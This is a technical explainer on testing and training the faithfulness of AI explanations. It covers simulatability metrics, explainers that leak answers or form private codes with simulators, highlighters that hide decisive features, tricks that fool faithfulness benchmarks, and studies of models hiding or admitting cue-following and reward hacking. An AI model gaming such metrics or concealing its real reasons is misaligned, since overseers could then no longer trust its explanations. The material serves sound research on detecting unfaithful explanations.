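LAS still gives some credit for leaks, so an explainer could raise its score by choosing where to leak. In the example above, it could restate the answer on the 31 questions the simulator had missed and write something empty on the other 69. Each restatement would turn a miss into a correct prediction, the empty texts would change nothing, and LAS would be 50. With two answer options, the simulator would guess correctly from about half of the empty texts, which would move them into the leaking group and reduce the score to about 24, still more than double the original 10.

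Hase and colleagues also tried training explainers for simulatability. They trained the explained model, which wrote its own explanations, alongside the simulator, and in the reinforcement-learning version each explanation earned this reward:

reward = α · P(y | x, e) − (1 − α) · P(y | e)

The first probability is the simulator's confidence in the model's answer given both the question and the explanation. The second is its confidence given only the explanation, and α sets the balance between them. When α is one half, an explanation that just restates the answer scores zero, because both probabilities are 1.

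The results were weak. With a gradient-based version of the same objective, the share of leaking explanations fell from 86% to 75% in one CoS-E comparison. But only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant, a rise from −15.8 to −10.1, and by this measure those explanations still made the model's answers harder to predict. The reinforcement-learning version was unstable, and in one case LAS dropped from −1.3 to −9.2. The best machine-written explanations on both datasets came from a model that had learned only from human examples and wrote a separate explanation for each possible answer.

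The explainer could also earn this reward by using a private code. The reward favours text that reveals little about the answer by itself but lets the simulator predict it once it sees the question. A good explanation can do that, but so can a word that stands for one answer after a short question and another after a long one. Because the simulator learns alongside the explainer, the two could converge on such a code, much as highlighted words can encode an answer. Hase and colleagues warn that joint training may widen the gap between how models and people read explanations. The optimized explanations became less similar to human ones in every comparison, which is consistent with a code but doesn't prove there was one.

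Human ratings don't help prevent leaks. When crowd workers rated these explanations, the strongest predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, and ratings did not track LAS. Adding a rating target to a forward target that isn't adjusted for leakage could therefore reward the same leaks twice.

A safer method is never to show the simulator an explanation of the question it has to predict. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built this way. GPT-4 reads ten similar questions with the explained model's answers and explanations, then predicts how likely that model is to say yes to a new question. The questions present unusual scenarios on topics such as moral dilemmas and power seeking. They have no objectively correct answer, so GPT-4 can't predict the model's answers just by solving them.

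Mills and colleagues tested four explanation methods, and none improved predictions over giving no explanations when averaged over all topics. GPT-4 did predict better when given explanations known to be true, so the failure wasn't simply an inability to use explanations. The two explained models were small by today's standards, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so their self-explanations may have been poor.

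### Simulators that don't need the explanation

Most tests use questions with correct answers, which a language-model simulator can often answer by itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for text classifiers. Their simulator reads a description of the task and some examples of the classifier's predictions with explanations, then predicts the classifier's output on new texts. They used equal numbers of texts that the classifier got right and wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

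A simulator that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Half the cases were classifier errors, so even if the simulator matched all the correct answers, it must also have matched at least 40% of the errors (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Balancing right and wrong cases, as Hase and Bansal did, doesn't fully solve the problem. Texts that are hard for the classifier may also be hard for a language model, which could then predict some of the classifier's mistakes without any information about it.

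Explanations added little to this. With three of the four simulators, the gains were fairly consistent, but the pattern reversed with the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. Explanations of very different quality could also score the same. In a task of telling dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for dentists with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor" and another used "Dentistry" and "teeth", yet both scored 0.712. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

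Poché and colleagues suspect that simulators mostly solve the task themselves and adjust their predictions only slightly in response to the explanations. Consistent with their suspicion, the gains were clearest on the hardest task, which included telling anger from annoyance. They tested only simulators with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might use the explanations more.

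An obvious repair is to hide the class names, so that the simulator has to predict labels such as "Class_0" and learn what they mean from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this repair with a fake method that explained each class by giving its real name. The fake method beat every real method of the same type, because once the simulator knew that Class_0 meant "surgeon", it could go back to solving the task itself. Removing the names from the explanations would not fully fix this, since synonyms and descriptions also reveal what the classes are.

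They recommend that anyone running such a test should:

- include extra cases that the explained model got wrong, since these show its particular behaviour;
- compare every method with one that merely leaks the label;
- use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report the results for each;
- repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report effect sizes as well as statistical significance;
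- choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

These problems would be worse in training. If the simulator makes the same prediction whichever explanation it reads, all the sampled explanations get the same score and the explainer learns nothing. If the labels are hidden, the explainer can get a higher score by naming the class than by describing anything the explained model did.

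### Evidence that self-explanations help

The most favourable results come from newer models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 of them, including models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They scored explanations by Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

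If explanations raise a simulator's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they have removed 10 of the 30 points of error, so NSG is 33%. An NSG of zero means the explanations made no difference on balance, and a negative NSG means they misled the simulator. When accuracy without explanations is close to 100%, the denominator is tiny and NSG becomes unreliable.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The model judged, for instance, whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is about to quit. The second case in a pair usually came from the same real data and differed from the first in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the model's answer to the second case. They always received the first case and the model's answer to it, but received the model's explanation in only one condition.

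The cases were kept close together to test the stated reasoning rather than general knowledge. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that it compared their weights. To predict the model's answer on whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the simulator also needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

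Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11% to 37%. The benefit varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars to 43% on diabetes. Random variation in the models' answers limits NSG, but it doesn't explain most of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, a simulator that always knew the model's most likely answer would reach 78%, while the explanations reached 36%.

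In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues caution that a good average may not be enough assurance for safety-critical uses.

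To check whether a model explains itself better than another model could, they also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The last column of the table is the second figure divided by the first.

| Explained model's family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
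| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Self-explanations were better in every model family, and the differences of 1.7 to 4.3 points are too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The Gemma models don't reason before answering, so their advantage can't come from access to a hidden chain of thought.

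But the table also shows that about nine-tenths of the benefit remains when the explanation comes from a model with no access to the explained model's internals. NSG does not distinguish between two possible causes. The two models may have reached the same answer for the same reasons, in which case the other model's explanation is also accurate, or both explanations may just help the simulator think about the task.

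*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. Llama-3-8B's chain of thought improved predictions of the model's own answers to other questions about the same passage by 24.0 points, and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. In one case, the simulator at first gave a founding date for an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The chain of thought stated that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and the simulator then correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. This correction would have helped the simulator predict the answer of any model that had read the passage carefully.

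### Language models and people as simulators

Explanations that help a language model predict another model's answers may not help a person do so. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gave similar tests to both. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language-model judge by about 30 points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The 28 human participants, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, improved from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700.

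Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct guess because of a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. One reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger. If these results hold more widely, training an explainer on a language-model simulator could make human readers more confident without making them much better at predicting the model's answers.

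Chen and colleagues had found GPT-4 to be a good stand-in for people, since it agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But their question was about the text, namely what answer the explanation implied. When Hong and Roth asked what the model would actually say, the language-model judge matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time. The average gain a developer reports also depends partly on the choice of follow-up questions, because people gained 6 points when the question came with extra background facts and lost 2 points on one set of questions written by a language model.

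Little of this evidence comes from explainers trained to be predictive. Mayne and colleagues suggest using NSG as a training incentive but did not try it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviours from models' replies to real user prompts and investigated the causes. Training models to give open-ended explanations of these behaviours had mixed results, but training them to predict whether a particular edit would change their behaviour worked considerably better.

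### What better predictions show about reasons

Mills and colleagues argue that an explanation must improve prediction to be both faithful and complete, since anyone who knew everything that determined a model's answers could predict them. This holds only if the reader can use the information. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful, but no person could predict anything from it. An explanation that doesn't improve prediction may be false, incomplete or unreadable, or it may be redundant because the simulator could already predict the answers.

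A gain is more informative, but it doesn't show that the stated reason was the real one. Suppose a lending model relies on an applicant's postcode and its explanation cites income. In most towns postcode and income are correlated, so a simulator that uses the explanation will usually predict the model's decision. The explanation helps with prediction but conceals the model's reliance on postcode, which a regulator would want to know about.

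Testing on related cases exposes this only if the cases separate income from postcode. Mayne and colleagues drew most of their cases from real data, partly to avoid implausible ones such as medically inconsistent patients. But when two related features change together in a real pair, a simulator can predict the answer correctly for the wrong reason. Changing one feature at a time would separate them, though Mayne and colleagues object that this misses decisions in which several factors interact. A developer who wants evidence about a particular factor's role needs cases that change that factor while holding fixed the features that usually change with it, even if few such cases occur naturally.

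## Explanations that select parts of the input

An explainer that writes sentences can raise a simulator's score by stating the answer. One that can only highlight words, pixels or table columns can also reveal the answer through its choice of what to highlight.

These explainers usually have two parts. A selector reads the whole input and picks a few pieces of it, which researchers call features. A predictor receives only those features, with everything else blanked out, and has to recover the output. Developers train the two together to increase this quantity:

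selection target = E[ log P(y | selected features) − λ · (number of features selected) ]

A larger λ raises the penalty for each highlight. In most of the experiments below, y is the correct label in a dataset. To explain a model instead, developers replace the labels with the model's answers. The method is popular because it is fast. A trained selector produces its highlights in one pass, whereas LIME has to run the model on many altered copies of each input.

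Suppose an input has three features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the answer is "yes" exactly when feature 3 is 1. The selector reads feature 3, then highlights feature 1 for "yes" and feature 2 for "no".

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Answer | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | feature 1 is 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | feature 1 is 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no | feature 2 is 1 |
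| 1 | 0 | 0 | no | feature 2 is 0 |

The predictor learns that a highlight in the first position means "yes" and is right every time, although features 1 and 2 have nothing to do with the answer. This scores as well as honestly highlighting feature 3. The pair can score better still by highlighting nothing for "no", which halves the average number of highlights.

### Codes in the choice of features

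Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that the target rewards such codes in general. If the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as possible answers, the best-scoring pair highlights at most one feature per input. The selector does the classification itself and encodes the result in the position of the highlight.

They demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels and only ten possible answers. L2X, a widely used method of this type, classified 96.0% of the digits correctly from a single pixel per image. A model given whole images reached 97.8%.

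Codes also appear in text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) reported signs that a selector was using some colour words for positive beer reviews and others for negative ones. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), Liu, Niu and colleagues give an example in which the selector highlighted only a full stop in a positive review. They also trained a predictor on randomly chosen tenths of reviews, and it reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. The first predictor's accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, which suggests that it had memorized the fragments. Even so, a predictor that has memorized meaningless fragments gives the selector bad feedback during training.

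### Switches that go unmarked

Jethani and colleagues also found that selectors leave out features that determine which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a blood test for heart damage. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan is the better guide to a patient's risk of dying, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can use the troponin result to choose which image to highlight and leave the blood test unmarked. The predictor can infer the result from which image it receives, but a doctor looking at the highlight would not learn that the blood test mattered.

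*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extends this to "switch features", where only the range that a value falls in matters. In one example, a café's profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales above it. Temperature is therefore always important. But if the system replaces unselected features with 0, the selector can blank out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor will learn that 0 means warm. Accuracy stays the same and each omission reduces the penalty by λ, so a selector that always keeps temperature no longer has the best score.

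They prove that a pair can hide a switch in this way at least as often as the switch falls in its most common range, so at least half the time for a switch with two equally likely ranges. The proof shows only that such a solution exists and scores better, not that training will find it. In their experiments on artificial data, though, INVASE, another jointly trained method, marked the switch in about 51% of cases, and L2X marked it in about 58%. If INVASE had always marked the switch, it would have found at least 99.8% of the relevant features instead of 83–90%.

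Hide&Seek fills unselected features with values drawn at random from the data, so the predictor has no fixed blank to interpret. Its median rate of marking the switch was 100%. Hide&Seek can't guarantee that replacements go undetected, because it draws each value separately and the predictor could in principle detect a combination that doesn't fit. Ellinson and colleagues found no sign of this in artificial data, even with strongly correlated features. The method was less accurate on real credit-card records with artificial labels, where 28–39% of the features it selected in the tests with a switch were irrelevant.

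### REAL-X, EVAL-X and how to pass the test

Jethani and colleagues proposed REAL-X to prevent the predictor from learning the selector's code. The predictor never trains on the selector's choices. It trains on examples in which each feature is kept or dropped with equal probability, and learns to answer from the features that remain. It therefore learns nothing from a highlight's position, and a lone pixel helps it only through the information in that pixel's value. The selector trains against this predictor.

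EVAL-X uses the same idea as a test. It trains a separate evaluator on random selections, then measures how well the evaluator can predict the answer from an explainer's highlights. A sharp drop from the accuracy of the explainer's own predictor suggests a code. These are the results for handwritten digits:

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
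| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The single pixels that L2X selected predicted the digit only slightly better than guessing among ten digits. On three artificial datasets, REAL-X selected the switch feature in every case, while L2X and INVASE selected it in 24–62% of cases.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, then passed the EVAL-X test with two methods that take only the answer from the classifier. On Movies, a dataset of film reviews, their classifier was 92.5% accurate, and they counted a drop in accuracy of more than 10% under EVAL-X as detection.

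The first method takes the classifier's answer and highlights the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the review that are most typical of that answer in the training data. The second searches for tokens that make the evaluator give the desired answer. With the evaluator's weights, this search needs only one token per review to match the classifier's accuracy exactly. To search without the weights, Hsia and colleagues trained four approximate copies of the evaluator and took a majority vote.

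| Tokens highlighted | EVAL-X accuracy, typical tokens | EVAL-X accuracy, tokens chosen with the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.7% | 80.0% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 83.0% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 91.0% |

The first method passed with 10 tokens or more and the second with 50 or more. The first method differs from the single-pixel code because a word like "wonderful" is evidence that a review is positive, and EVAL-X correctly gives credit for it. The problem is that the method chose the word to fit an answer it already had. In the running case of 100 questions with suggested answers, the silent explainer also fits its evidence to an existing answer when it argues for the model's answer without mentioning the suggestion.

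Choosing evidence to fit an answer also hides the evidence against it. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that this can happen with LIME and other common methods that compute highlights for one particular answer. In their hypothetical example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, and the discharge note includes the phrase "denies chest pain". If the highlights leave out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%. They recommend methods that preserve the probabilities of all the answers, not just the chosen one.

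### When EVAL-X prefers the hidden switch

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) respond to Hsia and colleagues by defining encoding precisely in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. A highlight encodes if knowing that the selector chose those features adds information about the answer beyond the features' values. They prove that an encoding explanation can never get the best possible EVAL-X score. But if no non-encoding explanation can reach that score, an encoding one may score higher than a non-encoding one.

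Their example has three features, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The answer copies a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, except that it is reversed 10% of the time. EVAL-X scores are average log-probabilities, so values closer to zero are better. For this example they work out as follows:

| What the selector highlights | Encodes? | Accuracy | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a or b it points to | no | 90% | −0.33 |
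| only a or b, whichever c points to | yes | 90% | −0.44 |
| always a | no | 70% | −0.61 |

With two highlights available, the honest selector wins. With only one, EVAL-X favours the selector that reads c and hides it.

REAL-X has the same weakness because it trains against the same kind of predictor. Puli and colleagues tested it on images made of four patches, in which a coloured patch determined which of two animal pictures supplied the answer. When allowed to select only one patch, REAL-X selected the relevant animal and left out the colour in every image. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, calculated the best accuracy a selector could achieve without leaking information, and REAL-X exceeded it. Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, but that holds only for tests like theirs,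 where it could select enough features to include the one that determines which others matter.

### Deleting or keeping the highlighted words

Another approach dispenses with the second predictor and runs the explained model itself on parts of the input. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence in its answer falls when the highlighted words e are deleted. Sufficiency measures how well its confidence holds up when only those words remain:

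comprehensiveness = P(y | x) − P(y | x without e)

sufficiency = P(y | e) − P(y | x)

If confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.4 after the deletion, comprehensiveness is 0.3. Higher is better for both scores in this version, and their sum can't exceed 1.

Researchers still use both scores to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the model's prediction changes when the highlighted text is deleted, and how often it stays the same when only the highlighted text is kept. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts the scores to generated text, where a model can often produce the same content from memory after the relevant sentences are removed.

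Hsia and colleagues exploited the difference between these fragments and ordinary text. They added a detector that recognised whether an input was a complete review, the highlighted words alone, or a review with those words removed. The original classifier still handled complete reviews, and their predictions and highlights stayed the same. The system assigned full confidence to the answer when it received only the highlighted words, and none when those words were removed.

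| Highlighting method, Movies | Comprehensiveness before | After | Sum of both scores before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

After the change, random words scored twice as high as LIME had before. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, LIME's combined score rose from 0.16 to 1.00, the maximum.

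This trick requires changing the explained model, so an explainer trained on a frozen model can't use it. The risk is greater when a model highlights its own reasons and trains on these scores, because it could learn to treat fragments differently without anyone building a detector. Retraining a model on the fragments would make them familiar, but Jethani and colleagues point out that the retrained model can then learn to read any code in the highlights.

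### Choosing a defence

Liu and colleagues defend against codes by adding an attacker. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can highlight a full stop in a negative review and make the predictor give the wrong answer. Training teaches the predictor to give both answers even odds on whatever the attacker selects. Afterwards, attacks succeeded only about half the time, which is chance level for two answers. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) also uses an adversary, and warns that a different check, in which the adversary tries to classify the input from the unselected part, can miss a code even when every feature is equally common under both answers.

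STRIPE-X, proposed by Puli and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score for any information carried by the choice of features. With a large enough penalty, it ranks every encoding explanation below every non-encoding one. They used it to test Llama 3 on short reviews that described a day and a film, then ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. The prompt told the model to select every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the ending that determined which adjective that was. Nobody had trained Llama 3 with a selector and predictor for this task, so explanations can omit such determining words even without joint training.

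SUWR, from Oosterhuis and colleagues, reveals features in steps and bases each choice only on the values already revealed. They prove that its selections can't leak information about unselected features. The first choice must follow the same rule for every input, because no values have been revealed yet. In tests with a switch feature, SUWR learned to reveal the switch first.

| Defence | What it blocks | What can still get through |
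|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained on random selections (REAL-X, EVAL-X) | Meaningless features used as a code | Evidence chosen to fit the answer; switches, when highlights are scarce |
| Random replacement values (Hide&Seek) | A blank that stands for one range of a switch | Replacements that clash with correlated features |
| Attacker (Liu and colleagues) | Tokens equally common under both answers | Words typical of the answer |
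| Penalty on the choice of features (STRIPE-X) | Codes and hidden switches | Anything its learned estimates miss |
| Selection in steps (SUWR) | All leaks about unselected features | Irrelevant features, especially in the blind first step |

Someone training a highlighter should therefore freeze the explained model and allow enough highlights to include any switch. Hsia and colleagues' typical-token method is a useful baseline, because a selector that scores no better may only be justifying the answer.

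Even SUWR's guarantee covers only its own predictor, which receives just the selected features. When the goal is to explain an existing model, that model has received the whole input and may have relied on something correlated with the highlighted feature, like the lending model that used postcode while its explanation highlighted income.

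## Training explanations to predict what an edit to the input would change

Changing an applicant's postcode but not their income shows whether a lending model relies on postcode. Training on counterfactual edits uses this kind of test to score explanations, rewarding an explanation only if it helps a simulator predict the model's answer to the edited input.

A persuasive explanation helps much less here than under the earlier targets, because nobody has to judge whether the reasons sound right. The simulator already has the original answer, so restating it doesn't raise the score. Arguing well for that answer can even lower the score. If a suggestion in the prompt decided the answer, an explanation that argues from the question's content will lead the simulator to wrongly predict the same answer after the suggestion is removed.

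### Why accuracy rewards silence

In the running example of 100 questions with suggested answers, the edit removes the suggestion, which changes 30 answers and leaves 70 unchanged. Suppose the simulator predicts a change whenever the explanation gives the suggestion as the reason for the answer, and otherwise predicts the answer the explanation supports.

| Explainer | Changed answers predicted (of 30) | Unchanged answers predicted (of 70) | Accuracy | G-mean |
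|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30 | 70 | 100% | 100% |
| Silent | 0 | 70 | 70% | 0% |
| Always-blaming | 30 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| Advocate | 20 | 60 | 80% | 76% |

The silent explainer tied with the honest one on forward simulation but now scores well below it. It still gets 70% accuracy without ever mentioning the suggestion, and it would score higher if fewer answers changed. The cues that Hase and Potts reserved for testing changed 16% of gpt-oss-120b's answers, so on 100 such questions a silent explainer would lead to 84 correct predictions. Suppose another explainer helps the simulator predict 12 of the 16 changes but also leads it to predict 14 changes that don't happen. The simulator would then make 12 + 70 = 82 correct predictions, so this explainer would have lower accuracy than the silent one.

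The G-mean, √(recall × specificity), reverses this ranking. Silence scores zero, while the other explainer scores √(12/16 × 70/84) = 79%.

G-mean needs a baseline too, because a simulator that could answer the questions correctly itself could match the advocate's 76% without an explanation. The advocate always argues for the correct answer, which this model gives on 80 of the 100 questions once the suggestions are gone. The problem is just as large with real models. On ARC, a set of science questions, Hase and Potts's simulator had a G-mean of 57% without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and 61% with it. Their training raised the G-mean with reasoning to 84% and left the G-mean without it unchanged, so the reasoning added 27 points instead of 4.

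### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts train a model's chain of thought, so the explained model is its own explainer. Counterfactual Simulation Training has five steps:

1. **Make the edits.** For cue-based training, the original question contains a planted cue and the edited question is the same without it. The six training cues include a professor's opinion, a tick beside one option and a fake answer key. The six test cues include a claim that the model gave this answer earlier and an answer from a ouija board. For general edits, a language model writes a related question, such as which organisms appear last after a forest fire instead of which appear first. Hase and Potts keep only general edits on which the explained model and the simulator disagree, so that the simulator can't succeed by solving the question itself.
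2. **Sample.** The model reasons and answers on both versions. By default, Hase and Potts take one response per original question for cues and 16 for general edits.
3. **Score.** The simulator reads the original question, reasoning and answer, then predicts the answer to the edited question. It also predicts without the reasoning, which gives the baseline.
4. **Rewrite failed reasoning.** If none of the sampled reasoning led to a correct prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, with up to ten attempts. When a cue changed the answer, the instructions ask for reasoning that first supports the answer the model gives without the cue, then announces that the cue has changed it. When the cue made no difference, the rewritten reasoning has to declare that.
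5. **Train.** The model learns from reasoning that led to correct predictions and is pushed away from reasoning that didn't. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to six rounds.

The loss for one example is:

loss = −R · log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

Here r⁺ is reasoning that let the simulator predict correctly, r⁻ is reasoning that didn't, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the answers that followed. The first term falls as r⁺ becomes more probable, and the second falls as r⁻ becomes less probable. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite.

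The weight R rises to 5 when the reasoning determines whether the simulator's prediction is right. Since most answers don't change, these cases would otherwise contribute little to training. But the extra weight also reinforces following the cue, as well as admitting it. Simulators rarely predict that a cue changed an answer without seeing the reasoning, so the reasoning can usually receive the higher weight only when the model followed the cue. Hase and Potts chose 5 because it kept the cues' influence roughly constant in the larger models, and they warn that higher values can increase that influence.

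### Large gains on cues, small gains elsewhere

With planted cues, training raised recall from 12% to 87% on SNLI, where gpt-oss-120b judges whether one sentence follows from another, while false positives stayed below 3%. G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. The simulator did no better than before when it couldn't see the reasoning, so the gain came from the reasoning and not from answers becoming easier to guess.

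One prompt describes a woman who ate the doughnut her husband was saving, and the user adds that they don't think this was wrong. Before training, the model called the act minor and agreed with the user. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would call this unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. A reader can infer from this that the model would have called the act unacceptable if the user had given no opinion.

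Much of the success came from rewriting. Hase and Potts compared it with pure reinforcement learning, which samples eight responses per question and rewrites none. They favoured reinforcement learning by giving it the type of simulator that suited it best. Rewriting still reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On unseen cues, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off at around 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it at 133.

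Asking Qwen3-235B for candour by describing the test in the prompt raised its G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter and 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models both scored 35% on unseen cues, so the larger model's explanations were no more candid. Training raised the smaller model's score to 61% and the larger model's to 70%.

Training helped little with cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. Training on these cues raised G-mean only from 53% to 57%, while training on cues that argue for an answer raised it from 34% to 72%. The two kinds of cue changed similar shares of answers, 18% and 22%, so weak influence doesn't explain the gap. The model fitted its training examples perfectly, but it hadn't learned when to make admissions on new questions.

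Training on general edits improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. The accuracy that the reasoning added over the baseline rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI, and from 1.5 to 3 on a dataset of questions about fairness. On two other datasets, accuracy improved because the model's answers became easier to predict, whether or not the simulator saw the reasoning. Accuracy did not improve on MMLU. Training on cues did not help with general edits, or vice versa.

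A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They put the cue only in the edited question, so the model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. The trained model guessed which cue to discuss, and might discuss an answer marked in a comment when the edited question quoted a professor. When an edit can change almost anything, a model has the same difficulty deciding which influences on its answer to mention.

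### Admitting a cue while learning to exploit it

A model that reports following cues may stop reporting it if later training rewards the answers those cues point to. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend, which here meant giving the wrong answer that a cue pointed to.

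Verbalization fine-tuning prepared the model by teaching it to disclose its reliance on a cue, whereas Ferreira and colleagues' repair discouraged that reliance. When a cue changed the model's answer and the reasoning didn't mention it, Claude minimally edited the reasoning the model had written without the cue so that it gave the cue's answer and explained why. When the cue made no difference, the cue-free reasoning stayed unchanged. The model then trained to imitate these examples.

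The preparation used only two cues. Turpin and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded following seven cues, and measured how often the model admitted following the other five:

| Preparation | Admissions before reinforcement learning | Admissions after | Undisclosed cue-following after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

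The admission rates are shares of the responses that the cue influenced, while the last column is a share of all responses. After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time. Training a model to ignore cues therefore gave no lasting protection and removed most of the few admissions that could have alerted a developer.

The 6% could mislead, because the last column doesn't count false admissions. An explainer that always blamed the cue would score a perfect zero. To check for this, Turpin and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, which is 50% for an explainer that always or never blames the cue. It rose from 68% to 77% during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57% as the model began admitting the cue almost every time. Nearly all those admissions were true, since the model in their set-up nearly always followed the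 cue, but a monitor could no longer use them to tell which answers had depended on the cue.

The admissions also became less informative. Early ones often named both the cue's answer and the one the model would otherwise have given, while later ones tended to mention only a hint. On prompts without a cue, the model's explanations sometimes described a bias towards the first options it had considered. Turpin and colleagues could not tell whether this bias was made up or a real effect of option order.

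Hase and Potts compared their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, with verbalization fine-tuning on MMLU using gpt-oss-120b. Their method raised G-mean by 27 points, and verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. Verbalization fine-tuning selects examples using a judge that looks for an admission in the text, while Counterfactual Simulation Training requires a simulator to predict the answer from the text. The simulator check is closer to what a reader needs. However, both studies tested cues fairly similar to the ones they trained on.

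### Finding causes that nobody planted

Planted cues are convenient because researchers know which part of the input to examine. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to study behaviour whose causes nobody knew in advance, so they built an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

The model being explained first answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, 30 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It then sets a yes/no question to detect that behaviour, and a separate model applies the same question to every later response. An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how much the behaviour's rate has changed. A thorough investigation tries 10 to 15 edits, including some meant to rule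 out rival explanations. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the agent's conclusion, and Karvonen and colleagues use an investigation for evaluation only if its average score is at least 8 out of 10.

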